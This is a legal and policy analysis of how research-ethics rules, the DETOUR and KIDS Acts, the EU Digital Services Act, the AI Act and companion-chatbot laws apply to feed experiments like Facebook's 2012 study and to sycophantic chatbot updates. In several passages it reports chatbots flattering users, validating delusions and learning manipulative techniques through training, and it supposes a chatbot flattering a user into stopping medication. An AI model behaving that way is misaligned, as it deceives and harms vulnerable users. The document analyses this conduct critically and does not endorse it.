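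### What the Common Rule covers

The Common Rule is part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. More than a dozen federal departments and agencies share the text, which they last revised in the Federal Register (2017). It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A person becomes a human subject when a researcher obtains information about them through interaction or intervention, or uses their identifiable private information. Intervention includes "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes, a description that fits reordering someone's news feed.

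The rule usually does not cover product tests because the federal government does not fund them. It generally applies only to research that the federal government conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, as the Maryland Attorney General (2002) explained in a letter about that state's law. The agencies that revised the rule considered extending it to all clinical trials at US institutions with federal research funding, but dropped the idea. Even that extension would not have covered a technology company that takes no federal research money.

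The definition of research also gives companies a way to avoid the rule. A company that compares two feeds to choose one can argue that it is studying its product rather than people in general. Facebook's 2012 experiment could be classed as either kind of study. Kramer and colleagues introduced it as one of the routine tests behind the feed, "a test of whether posts with emotional content are more engaging", and Cornell's review board accepted that Facebook had run it for "internal purposes". But their paper presented the results as evidence about how emotions spread between people, which is generalisable knowledge. The ambiguity had no legal consequence, because the rule did not bind Facebook and, as Verma noted, does not stop academics from using data a company has already collected.

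Academic partners can bring a company's experiment under review, since universities often review their staff's research whoever funds it, and many journals require such review. Review boards examined the MIT and OpenAI chatbot trial and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. But this works only if the academics join early enough to count as taking part in the research. Cornell decided that Hancock had not taken part, so Facebook could alter the feeds on its own, without Cornell's review, and share the results afterwards.

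### Exemptions for harmless interventions

The 2017 revision of the rule exempted research using "benign behavioral interventions" on adults from most of the rule's requirements. These interventions must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the researcher must have no reason to expect people will find them offensive or embarrassing. Participants must agree in advance. If researchers deceive participants about the study's nature or purpose, participants must also have agreed to being kept unaware or misled.

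A study in which volunteers spend an hour on a reordered feed could plausibly qualify for the exemption for mild interventions. The trial of warm and distant chatbots by Kirk and colleagues would not, because it lasted a month and the exemption covers only brief interventions. Facebook's experiment would not qualify either, however harmless it was, because the exemption requires participants to agree first and nobody had.

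### Maryland's wider law

Maryland removed the funding limit in 2002. *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*, as printed by FindLaw, requires anyone conducting research on a human subject to follow the federal regulations, even where those regulations would not otherwise apply. The law incorporates later federal revisions, according to Counsel Stack's *Maryland § 13-2001*. It also keeps the federal exemptions, though the Attorney General's letter quotes federal advice that researchers should not decide for themselves that their work is exempt. Review boards must show their minutes to anyone who asks, after removing confidential material. If a board had reviewed Facebook's experiment under this law, the public could have read its reasoning in the minutes.

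Grimmelmann and Henry relied on this law when they complained to Maryland's attorney general about Facebook's experiment in 2014. The experiment almost certainly included Marylanders. If half of the 689,003 participants were American, and Maryland's share of them matched its share of the US population (a little under 2%), about 6,500 lived in the state.

Maryland's law is limited in both scope and enforcement. It applies regardless of funding, but only to "research", so a company could argue that an ordinary A/B test falls outside it. The attorney general's office describes it as covering research conducted in Maryland, and it is debatable whether a company in California conducts research there by changing what a Maryland resident sees. As printed in Justia's *Maryland Health*, the law lets the attorney general seek court orders or other relief "to prevent" unlawful research, which is little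 use against a one-week experiment that became public more than two years later. The attorney general also cannot act if a federal agency has decided an investigation is unwarranted.

### Would a review board have waived consent in 2012?

Suppose that the Common Rule had applied, and that Facebook had asked a board in late 2011 for permission to skip informed consent. The version then in force, which California State University San Marcos' *Waiver Regulations* reproduces, allowed a board to waive consent or alter its contents if it found that:

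- the research involved no more than minimal risk
- the waiver would not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare
- the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver
- participants would receive further relevant information afterwards, "whenever appropriate"

The rule calls a risk minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. A reviewer could easily have decided that the experiment qualified, because people see gloomier posts anyway when their friends have a bad week, Facebook's ranking already left out many posts, and the hidden posts stayed on the friends' own pages.

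Another reviewer could have asked whose daily life the rule refers to, since the definition does not specify. Missing most of their friends' good news for a week might be unpleasant for a depressed person, even if it would be trivial for a contented one. Kramer and colleagues reported no screening for depression. If severe distress was as common among Facebook's users as in Tomitaka and colleagues' US data (about 3.6%), roughly 5,600 of the 155,000 people who lost positive posts had it. Kramer and colleagues also reported no age limit, and Facebook accepted users from the age of 13. The rule gives children extra protection, so a board would probably have asked Facebook to exclude them.

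The comparison with Facebook's usual filtering is also not fully reassuring. If a company's everyday adjustments count as daily life, then the more it routinely manipulates feeds, the more it may do to people in the name of research. The researchers' paper cites a study suggesting that lasting moods such as depression can spread through social networks, although the paper calls the results controversial. A board could reasonably have asked why an experiment that might spread low mood carried only minimal risk.

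The rule was also not designed for experiments this large. It defines risk by the probability and size of the harm, which a board normally judges for one participant at a time. Suppose that hiding positive posts lowered mood by 0.02 SD. Assuming a bell curve, about 170 more people in a group of 155,000 would cross a threshold for severe distress set 2 SD above the average. A board would see a risk of about one in 900 if it considered one participant and 170 cases if it considered the whole group, but neither figure was available in 2011.

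Hiding 10% of positive posts was probably a minimal risk, but hiding 90% of them from teenagers and depressed people is much harder to defend. A careful review board would have lowered the maximum share of posts hidden.

**Rights and welfare.** Users had no right to any particular ranking, so one reviewer might have concluded that a waiver would not take away any of their rights. But Facebook's policy did not mention research at the time, and the sample included anyone who used the site in English, so some participants probably lived in countries with stronger privacy laws. A reviewer who thought people have a right to know when researchers are experimenting on their emotions would have refused the waiver, whatever the risk.

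**Practicability.** If Facebook had told users that it was about to hide their friends' happy posts, they might have written differently. People who volunteer also differ from other users. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, the experiment needed about 39,000 people in each of its four groups, or 157,000 in total.

Asking for consent would probably still have been feasible. If people had joined at the same rate as in Meta's 2020 deactivation trial, about one in 530 of those invited, Facebook would have had to invite about 84 million of its more than 800 million users. Seeing a slightly different feed for a week is also much less demanding than deactivating an account for six weeks, so a larger share would probably have agreed.

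Because a board may alter consent instead of waiving it, Facebook could have kept the hypothesis private and asked people to accept unspecified changes to their feeds, as Stray and colleagues later did. The volunteers would have been less typical of Facebook's users, but that limitation doesn't make the research impracticable. However, the rule doesn't define "practicably", and a reviewer who thought that only a representative sample could answer the question might have granted the waiver.

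The easiest condition for Facebook to meet would have been informing participants afterwards, which it could have done by putting a notice in each participant's feed. Because the condition applies only "whenever appropriate", a reviewer might have argued that the notice would upset people more than the experiment had. That argument is weak here, given how people reacted when they learned of the experiment from the press.

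The current rule adds a condition for research that uses identifiable private information. The research must be impracticable without the information in identifiable form (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). Facebook had to link posts to accounts while the experiment ran, but it could have removed the identifiers before analysing the results.

A board could therefore have approved or rejected the study in good faith, but it would more likely have approved it with changes, such as a lower omission rate, a restriction to adults, a general request for consent and a notice at the end.

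### What the DETOUR Act would require

The latest version of the DETOUR Act is the U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023). Most of the bill concerns "dark patterns", interfaces that trick people into giving up data, but it also contains a consent rule for experiments.

The DETOUR Act would apply to any online service with more than 100 million "authenticated users" in a 30-day period, if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has jurisdiction over the company. Facebook would clearly qualify. ChatGPT probably would too, since 500 million people were using it each week by April 2025, although the bill does not define "authenticated". The bill would probably not cover smaller companion apps or the Zurich researchers, who were not working for Reddit.

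The DETOUR Act would bar a covered company from dividing its users into groups for "covered research" without each user's express consent. Accepting a general contract or service agreement would not count as consent, which would rule out Facebook's defence of its 2012 experiment. People under 17 could not consent, and the bill provides no way for parents to consent for them.

The company would also have to tell participants the general purpose of the research at least every 90 days, and let them withdraw. It would have to publish any covered research that aimed to promote engagement or "product conversion". If it discovered that it lacked proper consent, it would have to obtain that consent within two business days or delete the data.

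An independent review board could approve, change or reject each study. The company would appoint the board and register it with the FTC, disclosing its members' names, pay and conflicts of interest. The FTC would write rules to keep these boards independent. The bill does not specify how much risk is too much, whereas a board under the Common Rule must judge whether the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. A DETOUR board also could not waive consent, so a study that a university board could lawfully approve with a waiver would be illegal for Facebook.

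The FTC would enforce the Act as it enforces its rules against unfair or deceptive business practices. The bill gives users no right to sue.

### How the definition of an experiment shrank

The biggest change between versions concerns which experiments need consent.

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Almost any study of users' behaviour | Almost any study of users' behaviour | Interventions "designed" to alter or manipulate emotions |
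| Too young to consent | Under 13 | Under 13 | Under 17 |
| Data collected without consent | No specific rule | Delete it or stop the research | Delete it or stop the research |
| Right to withdraw later | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

The U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2019) defined an experiment as the study of "overt or observable actions and mental phenomena inferred from behavior". The think tank American Action Forum objected in *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* that this definition would cover ordinary A/B tests, of which Google ran about 7,000 in 2011. It also warned that companies would have to report every small change to their algorithms, which would help spammers work out how spam filters operate.

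The objection about A/B tests was sound. Under the 2019 text, a company that tried two spam filters on two groups of users would have needed consent from everyone involved, because it would have been studying observable behaviour. The objection about disclosure was overstated, because the 2019 bill required disclosure only of experiments meant to promote engagement or product conversion. The think tank also complained that it was unclear whether "authenticated users" meant people with accounts or just visitors, and whether it included people abroad. The 2023 version did not address this ambiguity.

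Limiting the bill to emotional interventions answered the main criticism but made the consent requirement depend on a company's purpose. Facebook's 2012 experiment would probably still need consent, although a lawyer could quote the paper's description of it as a test of engagement. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update probably would not, since OpenAI could credibly argue that it meant to make the model more helpful, not to change anyone's mood. A company could test how an infuriating feed affects clicks without getting the consent it would need to test whether a gentler feed makes people happier.

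The bill's other prohibitions cover designs with the "purpose or substantial effect" of doing harm, so they do not depend on purpose alone. Using the same words in the definition of research would cover more of the tests that affect mood. But a company often runs a test because it does not yet know the effect, so it could not always tell in advance whether it needed consent. A workable definition might cover tests whose effect on mood was reasonably foreseeable.

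Supporters have mostly praised parts of the bill other than its rules on experiments. In statements from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2022), advocacy groups welcomed its limits on dark patterns and on designs that encourage compulsive use by children. Two sponsors did mention experiments. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2020), Amy Klobuchar said that the bill would "prohibit behavioral experiments on users without their informed consent", and John Thune particularly applauded the transparency it would bring to research on promoting engagement. The 2023 version, which both senators also sponsored, would do much less to restrict such experiments or make engagement research transparent, because it now covers research on engagement only if that research is designed to alter emotions.

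### Four introductions and no vote

Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, introduced the bill in April 2019. A House version followed in December 2020. Members of both chambers reintroduced it in 2021, and senators introduced the latest version in July 2023. None of these bills reached a vote in either chamber. AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists the 2023 version as defunct. Its sponsors do not appear to have reintroduced it in the 2025–2026 Congress.

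Parts of the idea still appear in bills about children. The Kids Online Safety Act, as introduced in the U.S. Senate (2025), would ban platforms from conducting "market or product-focused research" on children under 13 and require a parent's consent for older minors. It also includes DETOUR's wording on small interface changes that come from testing users' preferences. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version on 5 August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

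The House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury reports. The package would prohibit such research on anyone under 17 unless the platform used it "solely" to improve privacy, security, transparency or safety, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*. Project Daisy, Meta's test of hidden like counts, sounds like safety research, but it might be illegal under this rule if Meta also used the results to see whether teenagers spent less time on Instagram.

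### Changes released to everyone at once

The DETOUR Act would probably not require consent for a new ranking system or chatbot model that a company released to all its users at once. Its consent rule applies when a company divides users into groups for research, and a general release has no groups. A gradual release temporarily separates users, but usually to catch faults rather than to study emotions. The rule would not have covered Facebook's 2018 ranking change or the general release of OpenAI's April 2025 update, although both reached far more people than the 2012 experiment.

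A release could fall partly under the bill if the company measured its effects. If Facebook had designed its 2018 change to improve users' mood and surveyed them before and after, the project might have counted as covered research even without separate groups. Facebook would then have had to disclose the research and submit it to a review board, but not to obtain consent. A company could avoid even those duties by not asking users how they felt. This is an extreme case of the worry that consent rules discourage testing.

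The bill's ban on encouraging compulsive use applies whether or not users are divided into groups, so it could cover a release to all users. But it covers only interfaces directed at children or teenagers. A court would have to decide whether a general-purpose feed or chatbot is directed at them, and whether a ranking formula is part of the "user interface".

The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act takes a more promising approach to releases because it would give platforms a duty of care. They would have to design features with reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, including some cases of anxiety and depression. This duty would apply whether a company tests a feature on 1% of its users or gives it to all of them. However, it would not cover adults, and the House bill omits it.

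## European Union law on mental wellbeing risks and manipulation

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to assess and reduce the harm their systems may do. The Kids Online Safety Act would protect only minors and the DETOUR Act would regulate experiments, but the DSA also covers adults and changes made to everyone's feed. The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation. Neither EU law gives users a general right to be asked before a company alters their feed or chatbot.

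### Assessing and reducing risks to wellbeing

The DSA's strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks, meaning society-wide harms that arise from how a service works or how people use it. These include serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental wellbeing. Companies must consider how their recommender systems, such as feed-ranking software, contribute to each risk. They must repeat the assessment every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks.

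Under Article 35, companies must then reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The law's examples include testing and adapting recommender systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

A recital in the DSA, an explanatory paragraph that guides the law's interpretation, suggests considering how many people a harm could affect. A 0.05 SD fall in everyone's mood could therefore count as a systemic risk, since by the earlier estimate it would push 160,000 to 280,000 more people per 100 million into severe distress.

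The DSA does not define "critical impact", so the company first judges whether a change needs an assessment beforehand. Nobody outside the company has to approve the assessment before the change goes ahead, so it is a much weaker check than review by an institutional review board.

The company must pay an independent auditor each year to check whether it has met its duties. It must publish the audit report and its risk assessment within three months of receiving the report, though it may remove confidential information. The first companies to fall under these rules assessed their risks in August 2023, but the public could not read the results until November 2024.

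Article 38 gives users some choice by requiring a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling them. This version need not be chronological, so a platform could show everyone the most popular posts, which may make users just as angry. There is also little evidence that the choice improves wellbeing, since Gauthier and colleagues found no significant gain from switching off X's algorithm.

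### Data access for researchers

Article 40 could make more company research public. Academics and others who pass vetting can request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU or to check whether a company's safeguards work. A national regulator decides on each request. Researchers outside universities, including those at nonprofits, can also get a service's publicly available data without full vetting. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to such public data.

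Detailed rules in force since October 2025 list A/B test results among the data that vetted researchers may request. They also require companies to publish an overview of the data they hold, which makes it easier for researchers to request studies unknown outside the company. A company can still object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The right covers only existing data, so a platform that has never surveyed its users' mood has no survey results to hand over, and researchers cannot use Article 40 to make it run an experiment.

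### What TikTok reported about its own feed

TikTok accepted in its 2025 risk assessment that its ranking may harm people even when every video follows the rules. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the company dealt with "Concentrated Content", its name for repeated recommendations on one theme. TikTok acknowledged that repeated viewing might damage wellbeing and that recommendations might prolong use.

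TikTok rated the severity of these harms "Medium-High" and their probability "Likely". It concluded that its safeguards reduced the overall risk from "Medium-High" to "Medium". These ratings also cover extended use and comparing oneself with others, so they do not show how much risk TikTok attributed to the ranking.

TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which breaks up runs of similar videos. TikTok does not specify in the report how much repetition it tolerates. To support the lower rating, it cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion applies to videos TikTok allows, so the number of removals cannot show whether it works. Readers also cannot tell whether "Medium" means an effect on mood of 0.02 SD or 0.2 SD.

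*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review, revealed by Bloomberg, of a control group of about 10% of users. TikTok had withheld from this group design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

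A single death cannot show whether the changes would have saved him, but the case shows that an A/B test can endanger people by withholding a protection as well as by adding something harmful. In a medical trial, participants would normally have agreed that they might not get the treatment, and an independent committee could have stopped the trial early. The DSA requires neither safeguard, but its duty to reduce risks effectively would make it hard to justify leaving a tenth of EU users without a protection the company believed in.

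### The addictive-design cases

The European Commission has not accepted TikTok's account of its risks. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026), it criticised the app's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. According to the Commission, TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

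Meta faced similar accusations in July over Instagram and Facebook. The European Commission also preliminarily found that people could easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, including those turned on by default for teenagers (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". A separate investigation into whether Meta's ranking draws minors into "rabbit holes" is still open.

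A third case, announced on 6 November, relates most directly to mood. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns repeated recommendations of videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. Investigators analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and chose material that was legal and within TikTok's rules, according to Martin. They concluded that dispersion did not work, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Officials told reporters that, to their knowledge, no regulator had taken such action against engagement-based ranking before.

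TikTok called this finding "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). All three findings are preliminary, so the companies can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine them.

The Commission has better evidence about what TikTok recommends than about what the Commission's proposed remedy would do. It wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask to see and stop using viewing time as a signal. This is worth trying because the Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues rebuilt from users' stated preferences were less angry and hostile, though such feeds might also reinforce echo chambers. But neither the redesigned feeds tested by Stray and colleagues nor the filter tested by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues improved wellbeing on average. The Commission could reasonably make TikTok test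 a new ranking on volunteers and survey their mood before adopting it for everyone.

Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis for the finding in the Meta case "contestable" and considers the finding easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. The DSA's binding articles do not mention addictive design, although a recital refers to interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addictions. The Commission therefore has to argue that addictive features create a serious risk to wellbeing, not merely that they exist. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the term "addictive design" first appeared in the binding part of an EU legislative text in two proposals from autumn 2026.

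### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it was the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, including the one on mental wellbeing, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

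The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. In many conversations ChatGPT never searches the web, and these conversations matter most for flattery and emotional dependence. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests that they could still be covered, because Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems" and the chat function could be one. The argument is plausible because the same model writes both kinds of answer, but neither the Commission nor a court has settled it. If the argument fails, OpenAI might have to assess how ChatGPT presents search results about depression but not how it talks to a depressed person.

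### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act applies to a chatbot whether or not it counts as a search engine. Its ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has applied to AI systems of any size since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To prove a breach, a regulator would have to establish four things.

For the prohibition to apply, the system must use a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Feed ranking is hard to describe as subliminal, because users can see the posts even if they do not know why the system chose them. A chatbot's flattery is also visible, but it is less clear whether it is "purposefully" manipulative when nobody at the company wanted it. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 acknowledge that a system can learn manipulative techniques by itself,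 for example because training on human feedback rewarded them. The chatbot in the experiment by Williams and colleagues learned to manipulate people in this way.

The technique must also have the purpose or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. A company can therefore break the rule without meaning to, but changing how someone feels is not enough unless the person also acts differently.

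The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and thereby lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Ordinary persuasion leaves that ability intact. A sad person can still weigh accurate information, but someone who has been told for weeks that their delusion is a brilliant discovery may no longer be able to.

Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person, someone else or a group. A recital mentions harm to psychological health. A psychiatric crisis would probably meet this threshold, but a few hours of low mood would not.

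Under the ban in Article 5(1)(a), the size of a mood shift matters less than whether it changed a decision. Suppose a new ranking system made 100 million people slightly more distressed, and 160,000 of them became severely distressed as a result. The harm to those people could well be significant, but the ban would not apply because the harm would come directly from what they read, without an impaired decision. The ban would be more likely to apply if a chatbot flattered a single user into stopping their medication and the user became ill.

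Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban might protect some users with serious mental illness, but it also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

### Consent to real-world testing

Article 61 of the AI Act requires informed consent when a developer tests a high-risk AI system on people in real-world conditions before putting it on the market. This rule would rarely cover a feed or chatbot. The developer must tell participants the purpose, conditions and expected length of the test, any inconvenience it may cause, and how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. Participants must consent before taking part and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. A national authority must also approve the testing plan, though 30 days without a response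 can count as approval.

The consent rule covers systems on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Feed ranking and general-purpose chat are not on the list. Emotion recognition is listed, but only when a system infers feelings from biometric data such as a face or voice. A voice assistant designed to detect sadness in someone's voice could therefore be covered, but software that judges a user's mood from typed messages normally would not be. The rule also excludes products already on the market, so it would not apply to most A/B tests even if the list were longer.

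Amendments passed in 2026 postponed the main requirements for systems on this list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The consent rule is in a separate chapter, which applied from 2 August 2026, and the amendments do not appear to have changed that date. Developers will have less reason to run formal tests until they must prove that their systems comply, so the rule may get little use before late 2027.

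### Harmful manipulation in the code of practice

Companies that make the most capable AI models have further duties under the AI Act. They can show compliance by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and OpenAI signed. The code's safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chapter requires developers to assess four named risks before release, including "harmful manipulation".

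The code defines this as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It focuses on large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions, especially when they cannot detect the influence. Covert political persuasion of the kind Velez and colleagues tested fits the definition well, but sycophancy does not, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone pushes people in whatever direction they were already going. The definition covers beliefs as well as behaviour, so it is broader than Article 5(1)(a), but it does not mention mood.

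Signing the code still committed OpenAI to examining a version of a risk it had stopped tracking. In April 2025, the company had removed persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework, its own policy on severe dangers. The code also requires companies to report serious incidents linked to their models, within 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. These reports would give regulators, but not the public, a fuller record of crises like those that Hill and Valentino-DeVries collected.

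### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

A further proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, would apply consumer law to manipulative and addictive products. The Commission published it on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and national governments have not yet taken positions on it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban online interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate" consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The ban would cover every business with an online interface, not only the largest platforms. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread breaches. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force.

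The proposal covers "economic behaviour", which includes continuing to use a service because it treats that as a commercial decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A companion app that makes people feel guilty for leaving could therefore break the law without selling them anything. Under the proposal, a misfortune can also make someone vulnerable, which could help a recently bereaved person whom the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might not cover. Still, a regulator would have to show manipulation or a distorted choice, so a feed that only made people sadder would probably remain lawful.

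*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal would provide an off switch for addictive features. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the plan leaves too much of the work to users. The Commission's own cases support this objection. It accused TikTok and Meta of relying on tools that did little to reduce use, and an off switch would have the same weakness if few people used it.

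The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would give children stronger protection. It is unrelated to the American bill of the same name. It would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule.

### Applying the law to a feed experiment and a chatbot update

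Suppose a platform repeated Facebook's 2012 experiment in the EU in 2027, and OpenAI released another update as sycophantic as the one in April 2025. The table is based on the assumption that ChatGPT's chat function counts as a related system under the DSA.

| Duty | Feed experiment | Chatbot update |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment beforehand | Probably not required | Probably required |
| Yearly risk assessment | Cover how ranking affects wellbeing | Cover how flattery affects wellbeing |
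| Reducing risks | Limit the posts hidden and protect vulnerable users | Test for sycophancy and fix or delay the update |
| Independent audit | Check compliance afterwards | Check compliance afterwards |
| Option without profiling | Offer one, though the experiment could include it | Little relevance to chat |
| Researchers' data access | Provide results to vetted researchers on request | Provide A/B results to vetted researchers on request |
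| AI Act manipulation ban | Probably no breach | Possible breach if flattery led to harmful decisions |
| Consent under Article 61 | Not required | Not required |
| Code of practice | Not applicable | Assess manipulation, but not clearly sycophancy |

The experiment would probably not have required an assessment beforehand because it was small and brief by a platform's standards. Even if all 689,003 participants had lived in the EU, they would have been only 1.5% of the 45 million users that make a platform "very large". A regulator could argue that hiding up to 90% of the positive posts in someone's feed has a critical impact on that person, but the law refers to the impact on systemic risks.

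Two other DSA rules might cause the platform more trouble. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms the main criteria their recommender systems use. Emotional tone was arguably a main criterion for anyone whose feed lost most of their friends' happy posts, so a platform that concealed it might break the rule. The platform would also have to keep the documents behind its risk assessments for at least three years, so the Commission could have access to evidence from the experiment long after it ended.

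The option without profiling would offer participants little protection. A platform could run the same experiment on that feed, because neither Facebook's word list nor its omission rates required a profile of the user's interests.

OpenAI would find it harder to avoid an assessment, because replacing ChatGPT's default model changes the product for every user. But the company has to predict the impact before release, which it failed to do with its tests in April 2025. OpenAI could hardly claim now that the risk was unforeseeable. If its staff again complained that a model was too eager to validate users, the Commission could demand those messages and ask why the company had ignored them.

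The AI Act's manipulation ban was already in force when OpenAI released the 2025 update, though the penalties did not start until August of that year. A regulator would have had to show that the model used a manipulative technique, and that users made harmful decisions, or were likely to, because their judgement was impaired. Examples of flattery would not have been enough. Records of individual conversations might provide this evidence for a few people, but OpenAI's A/B test could not, since it recorded which version users preferred and how often they came back.

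An audit would come too late to stop a bad update. OpenAI withdrew the faulty version within days, but its first audited risk assessment under the DSA may not be public until spring 2028.

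## Companion chatbot laws in California, New York and China

EU law applies to emotionally engaging chatbots through general rules on platforms, manipulation and consumer contracts, while New York, California and China have laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's took effect first, on 5 November 2025, and California's followed at the start of 2026. China's internet regulator published a draft on 27 December 2025. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reported that the regulator and four other government departments issued the final rules on 10 April 2026. The rules came into force on 15 July.

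### Which chatbots count as companions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, video game characters that can discuss little except the game, and simple voice assistants. ChatGPT probably counts, because it can remember earlier conversations and people use it for far more than technical help.

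The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) uses a narrower definition. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could apparently escape the law by stopping its chatbot from asking, unprompted, how the user feels. The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, and OpenAI could plausibly argue that this describes ChatGPT.

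China first defined the services it would regulate broadly, then narrowed the definition. The draft rules, published in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), covered any public AI service that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with people. Singer and Sheehan pointed out in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026) that this could describe nearly every public chatbot. The final text, translated in full by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers only *continuous* emotional interaction. It exempts work assistants, question-answering services and educational tools that do not involve such interaction.

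That leaves the problem of deciding when a conversation becomes emotional. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. A conversation would count as emotional if it met two of three criteria: the software actively recognises the user's emotions, the results affect its replies, and the replies follow a structured empathetic style. This test could bring a general-purpose chatbot under the rules halfway through a conversation about homework. The rules probably don't cover foreign chatbots at all, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

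### Notices and reminders

The table summarises the main duties. "Minors" are people under 18.

| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the user is talking to an AI | At the start, but no more than once a day | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | Always, with a further warning if the user seems dependent |
| Reminder in long sessions | Every three hours, that the chatbot is not human | Every three hours for known minors, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Every two hours, to watch the time |
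| User at risk of suicide or self-harm | Refer to crisis services | Refer to crisis services | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Lawsuits by injured users | Government regulators |

The rules on long sessions do not require anyone to stop. China's draft would have made companies advise users to pause after two hours, but the final text requires only a reminder about the time. The notice New York requires every three hours (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025) does not mention taking a break.

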